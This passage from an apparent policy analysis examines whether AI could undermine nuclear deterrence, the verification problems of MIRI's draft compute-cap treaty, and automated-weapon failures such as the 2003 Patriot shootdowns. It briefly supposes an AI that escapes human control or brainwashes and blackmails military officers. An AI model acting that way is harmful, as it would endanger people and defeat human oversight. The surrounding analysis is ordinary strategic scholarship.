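An attacker unwilling to lose a single city would need a success rate of about 99.9 per cent against each launcher, and would still run a one in ten risk of losing one. The last column is for a government prepared to lose one or two cities. Patell and Guest similarly say that the expected harm from retaliation has to fall below what the attacker considers an unacceptable disaster. The size of the arsenal matters as much as the attacker's tolerance. A 95 per cent success rate against each launcher gives a less than 1 per cent chance of destroying all of a force of 100, but a 60 per cent chance of destroying all of a force of ten.

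In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues in detail that AI could make a disarming strike feasible. Pimpale argues that the expense of such a strike, rather than the laws of physics, has protected nuclear forces so far. By the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold, and a country with a large lead in AI could then afford the satellites, drones and interceptors that the strike requires.

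### Finding submarines

American missile submarines have tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean to hide in, as Stefanick (2025) notes, and a brief sighting soon loses its value. An hour after a satellite spots a submarine moving at 5 knots, the submarine could be anywhere within about 250 square kilometres, and after a day, within roughly 150,000 square kilometres. An attacker has to follow every submarine at sea continuously and then sink them all within minutes.

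*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists a "transparent ocean", which would reveal where nuclear submarines are, as one of the superweapons that AI might make possible. Pimpale describes how it might work. Radar satellites would look for the faint wake that a submerged submarine leaves on the surface, laser satellites would detect hulls down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones would trail whatever the satellites found. AI would make the satellites cheap enough to launch in large numbers and let the drones operate on their own.

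China is trying to build a network of seabed sensors, relay buoys, ships, aircraft and satellites, with an AI system to combine their data. Horowitz (2026), in *China's Undersea Strategy*, told a US congressional commission in February that the network was still in research and prototyping. He considered an AI-enabled transparent ocean unlikely because communicating underwater is difficult, but expected the programme to become a threat to American submarines over time.

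Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, is more sceptical. Sanchez finds that, of the technologies in this debate, only AI processing of signals from passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, can improve the detection of missile submarines. Sanchez calls the gains "evolutionary rather than revolutionary" and considers a threat to the submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, a summary of a talk by Sanchez, explains that quantum sensors don't address what limits detection today, and that satellites and lasers would need advances far beyond what looks plausible.

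Sanchez and Pimpale flatly disagree about satellites. If Sanchez is right, a tenfold fall in cost wouldn't help the attacker, who would be buying thousands of copies of a sensor that can't detect its target. Sanchez's forecast rests partly on AI results in the unclassified literature, which is a weakness because navies don't publish their best sonar work.

Nuclear-powered submarines might also be detected by their antineutrinos, particles that every working reactor emits and that neither seawater nor shielding would block. *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos* (Hallsjö, 2026) calculates what a 20,000-tonne detector in the Strait of Gibraltar would register when a submarine with a 100-megawatt reactor passed three kilometres away at 18 knots. On average, it would record 1.6 particles from the submarine and 0.1 from other sources. An alarm set to go off at two particles would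 catch 51 per cent of such submarines. But the signal is proportional to the square of the speed, so slowing to 9 knots would cut the chance of detection to about 13 per cent on the same assumptions. Covering the 800-kilometre gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain equally well would take about 133 of these detectors.

Climate change may also be making submarines harder to detect. EHN's *Warming oceans could help submarines hide better from sonar detection* reports modelling by NATO scientists in which warmer surface water bends sound downwards, sharply reducing sonar range in parts of the North Atlantic and western Pacific. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, a colleague of Fearon's has suggested that the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no enemy navy could hunt them.

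### Tracking mobile launchers

Russia and China also put nuclear missiles on trucks. A truck is easy to destroy once an attacker knows where it is. AI could speed up the search by examining satellite radar images as they arrive, so that a truck spotted in one image is still nearby when the next one comes in.

A government can hide its trucks in tunnels and build decoys. With nine convincing decoys for every real launcher, an attacker that can't tell them apart needs ten times as many warheads. Fearon cites Edward Geist, who argues that combining many uncertain sensor readings into one reliable picture may be computationally intractable even for a superintelligence. Geist also argues that a defender can make the problem as hard as it likes by adding decoys.

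In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) doubted that a proposed American constellation of radar satellites could continuously track China's DF-31 missiles. But he also thought the missiles' survival was not guaranteed, given the size of the American arsenal.

Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that both countries keep their launchers in garrison in peacetime, at locations an attacker would know. This is the trucks' greatest weakness, and it has little to do with AI. Pimpale thinks a surprise attack in peacetime is the most feasible kind, because only a handful of submarines would be in unknown positions. Keeping some trucks on the road at all times would remove much of the weakness, but would mean moving nuclear weapons around the country every day.

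### Stopping the missiles that survive

An attacker with missile defences does not have to destroy every enemy missile before launch, because it can intercept some in flight. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting. If five missiles survived a US strike, the United States could fire eight interceptors at each and would have a 99 per cent chance of stopping all five, assuming there were no decoys and the interceptors failed independently. If one submarine with 100 warheads survived, the 44 interceptors would stop about 24 of the warheads.

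Pimpale would fill the gap with about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. The United States dropped a much smaller version of this plan after the Cold War because of its cost. President Trump's Golden Dome programme has revived the idea, using satellites that ram missiles while their engines are still burning.

The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much the defence must spend to counter each dollar spent on attack. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the attacker has the advantage. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the advantage shifts to the defender.

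However, that is a hundredfold cut. Pimpale forecasts a tenfold cut, which would only make the two prices equal. Even a tenfold cut looks difficult on Pimpale's evidence. Research and administration make up between roughly half and 70 per cent of spending at two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing and parts. Pimpale expects large savings there too, noting that a satellite's star tracker can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand.

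Orbits make the cost ratio worse for the defence, because a missile's engines burn for only a few minutes and most of the interceptors are over some other part of the world at any moment. If one in twenty were within reach of the launch site and each cost $100,000, the defence would spend $2 million for every interceptor it could use, twice the price of the missile. The fraction within reach depends on the enemy's geography and missiles, so Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) size the constellation separately for each adversary in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*.

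Even a perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon suggests that a country could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities along existing drug routes, or release underwater drones near its ports. Russia has developed Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, and Fearon thinks worry about American missile defence was part of the reason. AI might help catch smugglers, but it would have to catch all of them.

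### Attacking the command network

The survival calculation assumed that each launcher's fate was independent of the others'. An attack on nuclear command and control breaks this assumption because every launcher depends on the same chain of sensors, leaders and communications.

Suppose the attacker still has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of the 100 launchers, but also a 30 per cent chance of blocking the launch order with malware. The chance that no missile is fired back rises from 0.6 per cent to about 30 per cent. In the extreme case, one hidden fault decides whether the attacker destroys all the launchers or none. Each launcher still has a 95 per cent chance of being destroyed, but the chance of any retaliation drops from 99.4 per cent to 5 per cent, and the attacker would then face all 100 missiles.

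Attackers also depend on shared systems, where one failure can spoil many strikes at once. A satellite network might, when it works, let an attacker destroy each of a defender's roughly 100 launchers with 99.99 per cent reliability. But if there is a one in ten chance that the defender has learned to fool the network, and half of the launchers would then survive, the attacker runs a 10 per cent risk of retaliation by about 50 missiles. Buying more warheads would not reduce that risk, because they would rely on the same network.

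AI is already good at finding flaws in software, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that in an adversary's hands it could pose new threats to command and control. Pimpale doubts that anyone could hack a launch system outright. An attacker would more likely try to confuse or delay the defender's warning system for a few minutes. Missiles fired from a nearby submarine on a low trajectory could travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, while leaders would need at least fifteen to assess an attack and order a response.

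Fearon proposes disconnecting the critical systems from outside networks, protecting the remaining radio links with random codes printed on paper, and loading targets into missiles before launch so that they need no further instructions. He points out that communications can be repaired, so the attacker must still destroy the launchers while the network is down. He offers no defense against an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the officers in the chain of command, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five worst problems in a world with such an AI.

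### Could the defender keep up?

Fearon argues that even a superintelligence could not give a leader a trustworthy estimate of success, because thousands of steps would have to go right at once in an operation that nobody can rehearse against the real enemy. This argument does not depend on any one countermeasure. The table shows how much the result changes when reliability rises from 99 to 99.9 per cent. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a weapon fails less than once in a thousand attempts takes about 3,000 realistic tests without a failure. An attacker can test its missiles, but it can't run even one realistic test of its whole plan for finding the other side's submarines and trucks on the day of the attack.

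Hendrycks and his co-authors would say that this argument takes too narrow a view of superintelligence. They describe it as a way to "fast-track all future military innovation", which may include weapons nobody has yet imagined. They also distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can overwhelm its rivals in everything short of nuclear war, from a "strategic monopoly", in which even the nuclear balance collapses. Fearon argues mainly against the possibility of a strategic monopoly. AI-enabled cyberweapons and drones could still give a country a great deal of subnuclear dominance, although he thinks a nuclear state could resist coercion over its vital interests.

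Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI might make the ocean transparent or pinpoint every mobile launcher, but they don't show how. Katzke and Futerman say that they assume a decisive advantage rather than argue for it. So neither group answers Fearon on the engineering. Fearon also complains that no sensible policy is possible if we assume AI can do anything physics allows, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. That is a good objection to planning around unlimited AI, but it doesn't rule out an unexpected breakthrough.

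The harder problem for Fearon is speed. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of America's new Columbia-class missile submarines. Construction of the first began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is due to serve until late in the century. An adversary whose AI found a weakness in the design could exploit it long before a replacement was ready. Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough AI lead could become able to disarm a nuclear power in two to five years, and that it would keep finding ways around the defender's countermeasures faster than the defender could invent them.

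But some of the defender's best moves are quick. It can send trucks out of their garrisons within hours and put more of its existing submarines to sea within weeks. The attacker first has to build and launch a huge constellation, which would be hard to miss, although Pimpale suggests that a state might disguise orbiting weapons as data centres in space.

For large and varied arsenals such as those of the United States and Russia, Fearon has the stronger case on present evidence. An attacker would need several technologies to work at once, and the most important, tracking submarines, is the furthest from reach according to Sanchez's survey. States with only a few launchers are less safe, because a strike that is good but far from perfect might disarm them.

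This suggests that treaties could also limit military hardware other than computers. Pimpale mentions caps on satellite constellations or interceptors, as well as on the computing power used for military research, but sees little reason for the leading country to sign. A cap on interceptors would make the leader's AI less frightening, because the leader would lack the interceptors to stop the missiles that survived its attack, but it would not slow the race for advanced AI.

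### When leaders believe it anyway

In September 2025, DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* reported on a Chinese study of an AI system said to detect 95 per cent of submarines, and suggested that the claim might be psychological warfare. Asia Times cites Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal, analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, who note that this would require many layers of connected sensors and, presumably, extensive data on the sound and other traces of each target. But an admiral who reads the claim cannot be sure that China lacks these sensors and data.

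*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* treats technological progress and beliefs about that progress as separate influences on the nuclear risks that countries take. The formula in the first section shows how beliefs alone can be dangerous. There, a state that expected to lose 90 by starting a war and 100 by being attacked would strike first only if it was more than 90 per cent sure that its rival would. Suppose its leaders become convinced that a first strike by the rival would disarm them and leave them at its mercy, so they raise their expected loss from being attacked to 180. They would then strike first if they were more than 50 per cent sure that the rival would, whether or not it could really disarm them.

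Pimpale expects governments to react well before anyone has built the satellites and interceptors, by enlarging their arsenals, shortening the time for decisions and relying more on launching at the first warning of an attack. Some might also let machines make part of the launch decision. Fearon thinks a cold-blooded first strike is unlikely even if AI improves its chances of success, and worries more about two frightened governments in a crisis. It may take little to set off such reactions. Russia developed Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo, in response to American missile defences, even though no American defence could have stopped its existing missiles.

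Reassurance is difficult because the best evidence is secret. A navy cannot prove that its submarines are safe without revealing how they avoid detection, and a state that has failed to find its rival's submarines gains nothing by admitting it.

Wrongly hoping that AI could disarm a nuclear rival can do as much harm as wrongly fearing it. According to Pimpale, a secret American study in 1983 found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. A government with similar hopes for superintelligence has a reason to race for it, even if its rivals' submarines turn out to be as hard to find as ever. Those rivals will have to respond long before anyone learns whether the hope was justified.

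## A treaty that caps computing power: the MIRI draft

A government that fears that a rival will suddenly pull ahead in AI needs evidence that this won't happen. The most detailed plan for providing that evidence comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty in fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues republished the proposal in conference proceedings in July 2026, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the same limits as the treaty.

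MIRI's draft treaty is mainly meant to stop anyone from building an AI that escapes human control. MIRI says a halt would also reduce other dangers, including war, and thinks governments could support one for such reasons alone. Some of the treaty's clauses, however, make more sense for preventing extinction than for preventing war.

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council in which each has a veto. A technical body under the Council would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and adjust the limits. Other countries would join later. MIRI conceded in 2025 that the political will for the treaty did not exist, and outlined steps toward it, starting with joint declarations and hotlines. By September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had made new commitments on a slowdown, which the Atlantic Council assessed in *What the proposed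 AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026).

### What the draft would limit

The main cap applies to training, the computation that sets a model's internal parameters. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The treaty would ban training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or continuing to train an existing one with more than 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese on-site inspector, who would check the code first. Smaller runs would need no permission.

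These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a run at the 10²⁴ limit would cost around a million dollars. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the limits are low as a precaution, because nobody can tell what a model will be able to do before training it or how much computing a superintelligence would need. For a worried rival, the cap rules out the most familiar way the other side could gain a sudden lead, a much bigger training run.

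The draft would also require any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to be kept in a declared facility. Each government would have 120 days to find all such clusters on its territory and submit a register of their locations, types and quantities, and would then have to update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Broken chips would still count until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed. Monitors would also track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones.

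With a register, each side can estimate the largest leap its rival could make and how soon. But 120 days seems optimistic, because the draft's own appendix on finding chips allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips.

Owners could keep running existing models on registered chips. To make sure nobody trained new ones, the technical body could install cameras, measure power use, or require slow cables between chips, since training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model does.

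A cap on computing alone would become less effective as better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, and that the transformer architecture behind today's language models alone cut it by a factor of 7.2. The draft would therefore also ban research into much more efficient training, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. States could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited work.

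Enforcing this means monitoring the people who do the research. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 research staff, few enough for monitors to interview many of them and notice when they change jobs. This part of the treaty addresses leads that a register of chips would miss, those gained by discovering how to make existing chips far more productive. It is also the hardest part to check, and Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach without attracting attention.

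Any member could request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site. If the Executive Council approved unanimously, the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. The unanimity rule means the United States or China could block an inspection of its own site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes to stop it.

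If one power blocked an inspection, the refusal would be weak evidence of cheating, because a government with an ordinary military secret in the building would refuse too. The other power would have to rely on its own intelligence services, which the treaty forbids anyone to obstruct, and on whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum.

A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then order extra monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, Article XII would let members use cyberattacks or military force against the offending facilities. A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its registered clusters and chipmaking equipment. Others could still attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence.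 MIRI presents the complaints procedure and the orderly exit as ways to avert war, since they give a frightened government other options to try before attacking.

### A thousand chips for twelve days

An H100 working at half its theoretical speed, in the 8-bit arithmetic now common in training, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A thousand of them perform 10¹⁸ a second and reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 11.7 days. The table gives Scher and colleagues' figures for other cluster sizes and the methods they think would be very useful to foreign inspectors. The power column is based on 700 watts per chip and excludes cooling.

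| H100s or equivalent | Time to 10²² FLOP (approval needed) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (illegal above this) | Power | Very useful for finding it from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | 70 MW | Satellites, electricity data, sales records, whistleblowers |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 7 MW | The same, plus watching the black market |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | 0.7 MW | Sales records, whistleblowers, the black market |
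| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | 70 kW | Sales records, whistleblowers, the black market |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 11 kW | Sales records, whistleblowers, the black market |

Newer chips shorten these times. A single rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips has roughly the computing power of 180 H100s and would reach the limit in about two months.

A thousand H100s fit into about 125 servers, so satellites would be of limited help in finding them. Inspectors who entered the building would recognise it at once from its server racks and cooling equipment, but they would need a gap in the sales records or an employee willing to talk to find it in the first place.

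Inspectors would also need to be quick. If the accusing country first asked for an explanation, it might wait five days for an answer and another day for access, and by then the run would be half finished. With 10,000 chips, the run would take only four hours longer than the notice given for an inspection. Inspectors therefore can't count on catching an illegal run in progress. They have to find the chips beforehand, so the treaty's effectiveness depends on how well its register tracks them.

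*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that outsiders could detect most facilities down to about 10,000 H100s if nobody tried to hide them, but could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state did try. Ten thousand H100s running for a year would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, 300 times the limit. The drafters estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The uncertainty in that estimate is several times larger than the biggest site a state might be able to hide. Some people have suggested putting secret data centres under the sea, but *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) says it is unclear whether this is feasible at the scale needed to train a leading model.

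### How a cap could bring war closer

When everyone is racing, a secret project with 10,000 chips is one of many and probably not the best. Once everyone else has stopped, it may be the only one moving. Suppose a government would gain *G* from a secret project that stayed hidden and lose *L* if others exposed it. If *h* is the chance of staying hidden, cheating pays when

*h* × *G* > (1 − *h*) × *L*

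Let *L* be 6. Under a loose cap that allows rivals to keep advancing, the project might be worth 4, and cheating is worthwhile only if its chance of staying hidden is above 60 per cent. Under a strict cap that stops them, the project might be worth 14, and any chance above 30 per cent is enough. A stricter cap therefore needs better inspection but is harder to inspect, because smaller and less conspicuous clusters can break it. MIRI acknowledges that practical monitoring favours higher thresholds and that inspectors probably can't monitor 16-chip clusters reliably. It gave this little weight because it was more worried about setting the limit too high.

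Suspicion could damage the treaty even if nobody cheated. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. A country that has obeyed the treaty cannot prove that it has no hidden site, and a rival that has stopped its own programme has more to fear from such a site than it did before.

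The drafters reply that a large secret project needs chips, builders and researchers, any of which might give it away, and that the ban on research would deprive it of new ideas from outside. They also argue that there is no real incentive to cheat, since the winner of a race to superintelligence would die with everybody else. In the formula, this makes *G* negative, but only for governments that believe it. A government that doesn't might still sign to slow its rivals, as Dodge and Hochberg expect China to do. They think American courts would hold American companies to the rules while the Chinese Communist Party made sure that nobody followed them in China, as Germany evaded the Treaty of Versailles. The draft would station American inspectors in China rather than leave enforcement to Chinese courts. But China could veto a challenge inspection, which strengthens Dodge and Hochberg's case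 considerably.

A country could break out of the treaty quickly even without a hidden site. The treaty leaves most chips in existence, so a country that expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 chips could exceed the limit the same day. Scher and colleagues accept that destroying the chips and the factories would be safer against this, since rebuilding might take a decade or more. They kept the chips so that people could go on using today's AI. They mention, as an optional safeguard, a pair of kill switches that would let each power permanently shut down the other's clusters. The switches would slow a breakout, but a state might fear that its rival would use them in a crisis.

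The draft's two aims conflict in its clause on force. Article II treats any unauthorised training run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Under Article XII, credible evidence of such an attempt can justify an attack. A million-dollar training run could therefore give one nuclear power a legal case for bombing another. The draft requires force to be necessary and proportionate, and other measures to come first except in emergencies. The attacker must publish its reasons, take no territory and stop when the threat is gone. Members also promise not to retaliate against a measured attack of this kind or treat it as a provocation.

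A nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise after missiles have hit its data centres. The Executive Council would review the attack, but the United States or China could veto any finding against itself. The draft's precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998, but neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons.

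Scher and colleagues answer that states will use force against a programme they think could kill everyone, whatever a treaty says, and that explicit rules make the threat clearer and less likely to be abused. MIRI has also compared the agreement to a defensive military coalition. The comparison is reasonable when Washington and Beijing act together against a smaller country. But if one of them acts against the other, Article XII permits the preventive attack that a compute limit is supposed to make unnecessary. It also makes sabotage, which Hendrycks and his co-authors offer as an alternative to a treaty, the treaty's last resort. People who think the alternative is extinction may accept the risk of war between the two. If the cap is mainly meant to prevent war, the text would be better without provisions for force between them, even though the treaty would then deter cheating less.

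A freeze would also preserve the American lead. The draft lets everyone keep using models trained before it takes effect, so American companies would keep their best systems, and Chinese companies could not train models to match them. In 2025 the drafters estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A mutual halt could make that lead last for decades. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and thinks the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get an agreement. But Dodge and Hochberg think China wants arms control because it would slow the United States. Both views could be right if China would welcome a slowdown it could evade but reject a freeze that inspectors could enforce.

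The drafters consider the ranking problem mostly from the American side, and they list the loss of the US technological lead among their plan's drawbacks. They offer China an equal vote on the Council and access to chips for permitted uses. They argue that any loss of position is better than a race to superintelligence.

The frozen ranking seems less serious as a cause of war than the other two problems. A state that stays in second place does not expect to grow weaker, so it has less to gain from attacking now. The leader also no longer has to fear that its rival will catch up, which Burdette and Demelash thought was the more likely motive. China's objection is a bigger obstacle to signing the treaty than to keeping the peace under it. The danger would return if the freeze were about to end, because the country with more chips would start the next race ahead. The draft partly addresses this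 by letting the Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.

### Small models and large thresholds

These provisions would have little effect on the armed boats in the disputed strait. Suppose a navy wants software that recognises enemy ships in camera images. Processing one image takes 50 billion operations, and training on it takes three times as many. If the navy trains on 100,000 images, a hundred times each, the total is 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is less than a six-thousandth of the level at which the treaty would require approval, and one H100 would complete the training in about 25 minutes.

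*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, January 2026) argues that computing power is a poor measure of weapon potential for this reason. Ukraine's armed forces use models with only millions of parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models. They run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a compact computer with roughly a fourteenth of the computing power of an H200, a high-end data-centre chip. The paper also describes Zhousidun, a Chinese-made set of images for training software to find the radars and missile systems on American and allied destroyers. With data like this, an attacker may need very little computing power.

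The MIRI draft encourages research on robotics for specific tasks and allows exemptions from the training cap for self-driving vehicles, whose technology is close to what an uncrewed boat needs to steer itself. Military data centres could receive lighter inspections than civilian ones. So a cap would still leave the strait exposed to mistaken targeting, return fire within seconds, and swarms that keep fighting after a ceasefire.

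Large models that already exist would also stay in use, in military headquarters as well as offices. Dodge and Hochberg note that by April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser. A treaty signed after that would stop companies from training larger successors but would not ban the use of Mythos. An army could also run an existing model for longer on each problem, which can improve its answers without counting as training.

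MIRI lists similar weaknesses in its own measure. Good data or a better algorithm can make a model more capable than one trained with more computing. Researchers know much less about the effect of computing used after the initial training than during it, and they still disagree about how to count some operations. The draft also assumes that existing models can't do much AI research by themselves. That seemed reasonable in August 2025, but it becomes less safe as models improve, because inspectors can detect the training of a new model more easily than they can tell what a running one is working on.

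Gupta and Reddie's argument is conclusive against using a compute limit to control weapons in general. It is weaker against a cap meant to stop a race for superintelligence, because even an excellent ship detector will not give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. The two dangers could still overlap. If many small, cheap systems together changed the balance between two armed forces, a government might fear lasting inferiority even though no one had broken the cap.

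The US government set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 2023 and drew up wider controls on chips and models in January 2025. It announced the withdrawal of those controls within four months, and in December 2025 it allowed sales of H200 chips to approved Chinese customers for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie also think the limits gave way easily because nobody had defined the harm they were meant to prevent, which left industry and diplomats free to bargain over a number. The MIRI draft specifies the harm it is meant to prevent and requires both powers to agree before anyone relaxes a threshold. But nobody knows how much computing leads to that harm, so both governments could still bargain over the number whenever they wanted faster growth.

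Gupta and Reddie would regulate weapons according to intent and the abilities they demonstrate in regularly updated tests. Such tests would catch a small targeting model that a compute limit misses. But inspectors would need the software itself to test a rival's weapons, and no armed force is likely to hand it over.

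## Automated systems that failed at speed: Patriot in 2003 and the 2010 stock market crash

Armed forces had weapons that could fire by themselves long before they had the small AI models that a compute cap would miss. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of these weapons, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system, killed three allied airmen. Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them by computer and shoots them down with guided missiles. Its crews had to decide how far to trust the machine's judgement when they had almost no time to check it. A navy with armed boats in a disputed strait has the same problem, although Patriot wasn't AI in today's sense.

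Patriot has two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit by mistake. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to manage each step of an interception. Hawley thinks Patriot's apparent success in that war made the Army complacent. It then cut training and staffed the system with less experienced crews.

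### The Patriot shootings

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw it displayed as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent the electronic challenge that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

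The British inquiry found many causes. Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered models from around the world, not just those Iraq might have, and a jet coming in to land happened to meet them. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without alerting its crew. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning isolated, not automatic. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, but the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), American investigators found no negligence and concluded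 that the crew had followed the rules of engagement.

Shortly afterwards, a Patriot radar targeted an American F-16, which destroyed it, according to FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet*. The pilot had mistaken the battery for an enemy one. This is the closest the war came to flash escalation, because one side's automated system drew fire from someone who misread it.

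Commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by putting launchers on standby. The system stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, so commanders could check each target again before firing. On 2 April, by Hawley's account, radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. Because they were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor turned on its seeker near the missile's expected position and found a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

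The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarised a different account from US Central Command. In that account, two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for a missile, and each one's report made the others more confident. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. If Hawley is right that nobody decided to fire, a rule requiring human approval might have saved White, but in Central Command's account people did approve the shot, based on several reports that may all have shared one error.

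After White's death, the US Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot, barred the batteries from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Similar limits were still in force in 2017. The Army increased oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley reports that crews still made the same kinds of mistake in later tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Other systems have the problem too. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025).

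The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles in 2003. Crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did damage. But the board thought the "largely automatic" way of operating Patriot suited a heavy missile attack better than a war with nine missiles and 41,000 coalition flights.

Two wrong shots in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about one in 20,000, but those shots made up 18 per cent of American Patriot engagements in the war. The table keeps the air traffic and the number of errors fixed and varies only the number of missiles. The second and third rows are invented.

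| Situation | Innocent flights | Missiles engaged | Aircraft shot down in error | Errors as a share of engagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 41,000 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| Heavy missile attack | 41,000 | 500 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Crisis without an attack | 41,000 | 0 | 2 | 100% |

The automatic mode that protects troops under bombardment is most dangerous in a crisis that two governments are trying to keep from becoming a war, because every automatic engagement is then a mistake.

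### The crash of 6 May 2010

The 2010 crash involved many automated systems with different owners, and it unfolded faster than the people in charge could follow. A joint report by two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, begins its account at 2:32 p.m., when an investment company's computer program started selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company wanted to protect itself against a fall in share prices. It had set the program to make up 9 per cent of trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

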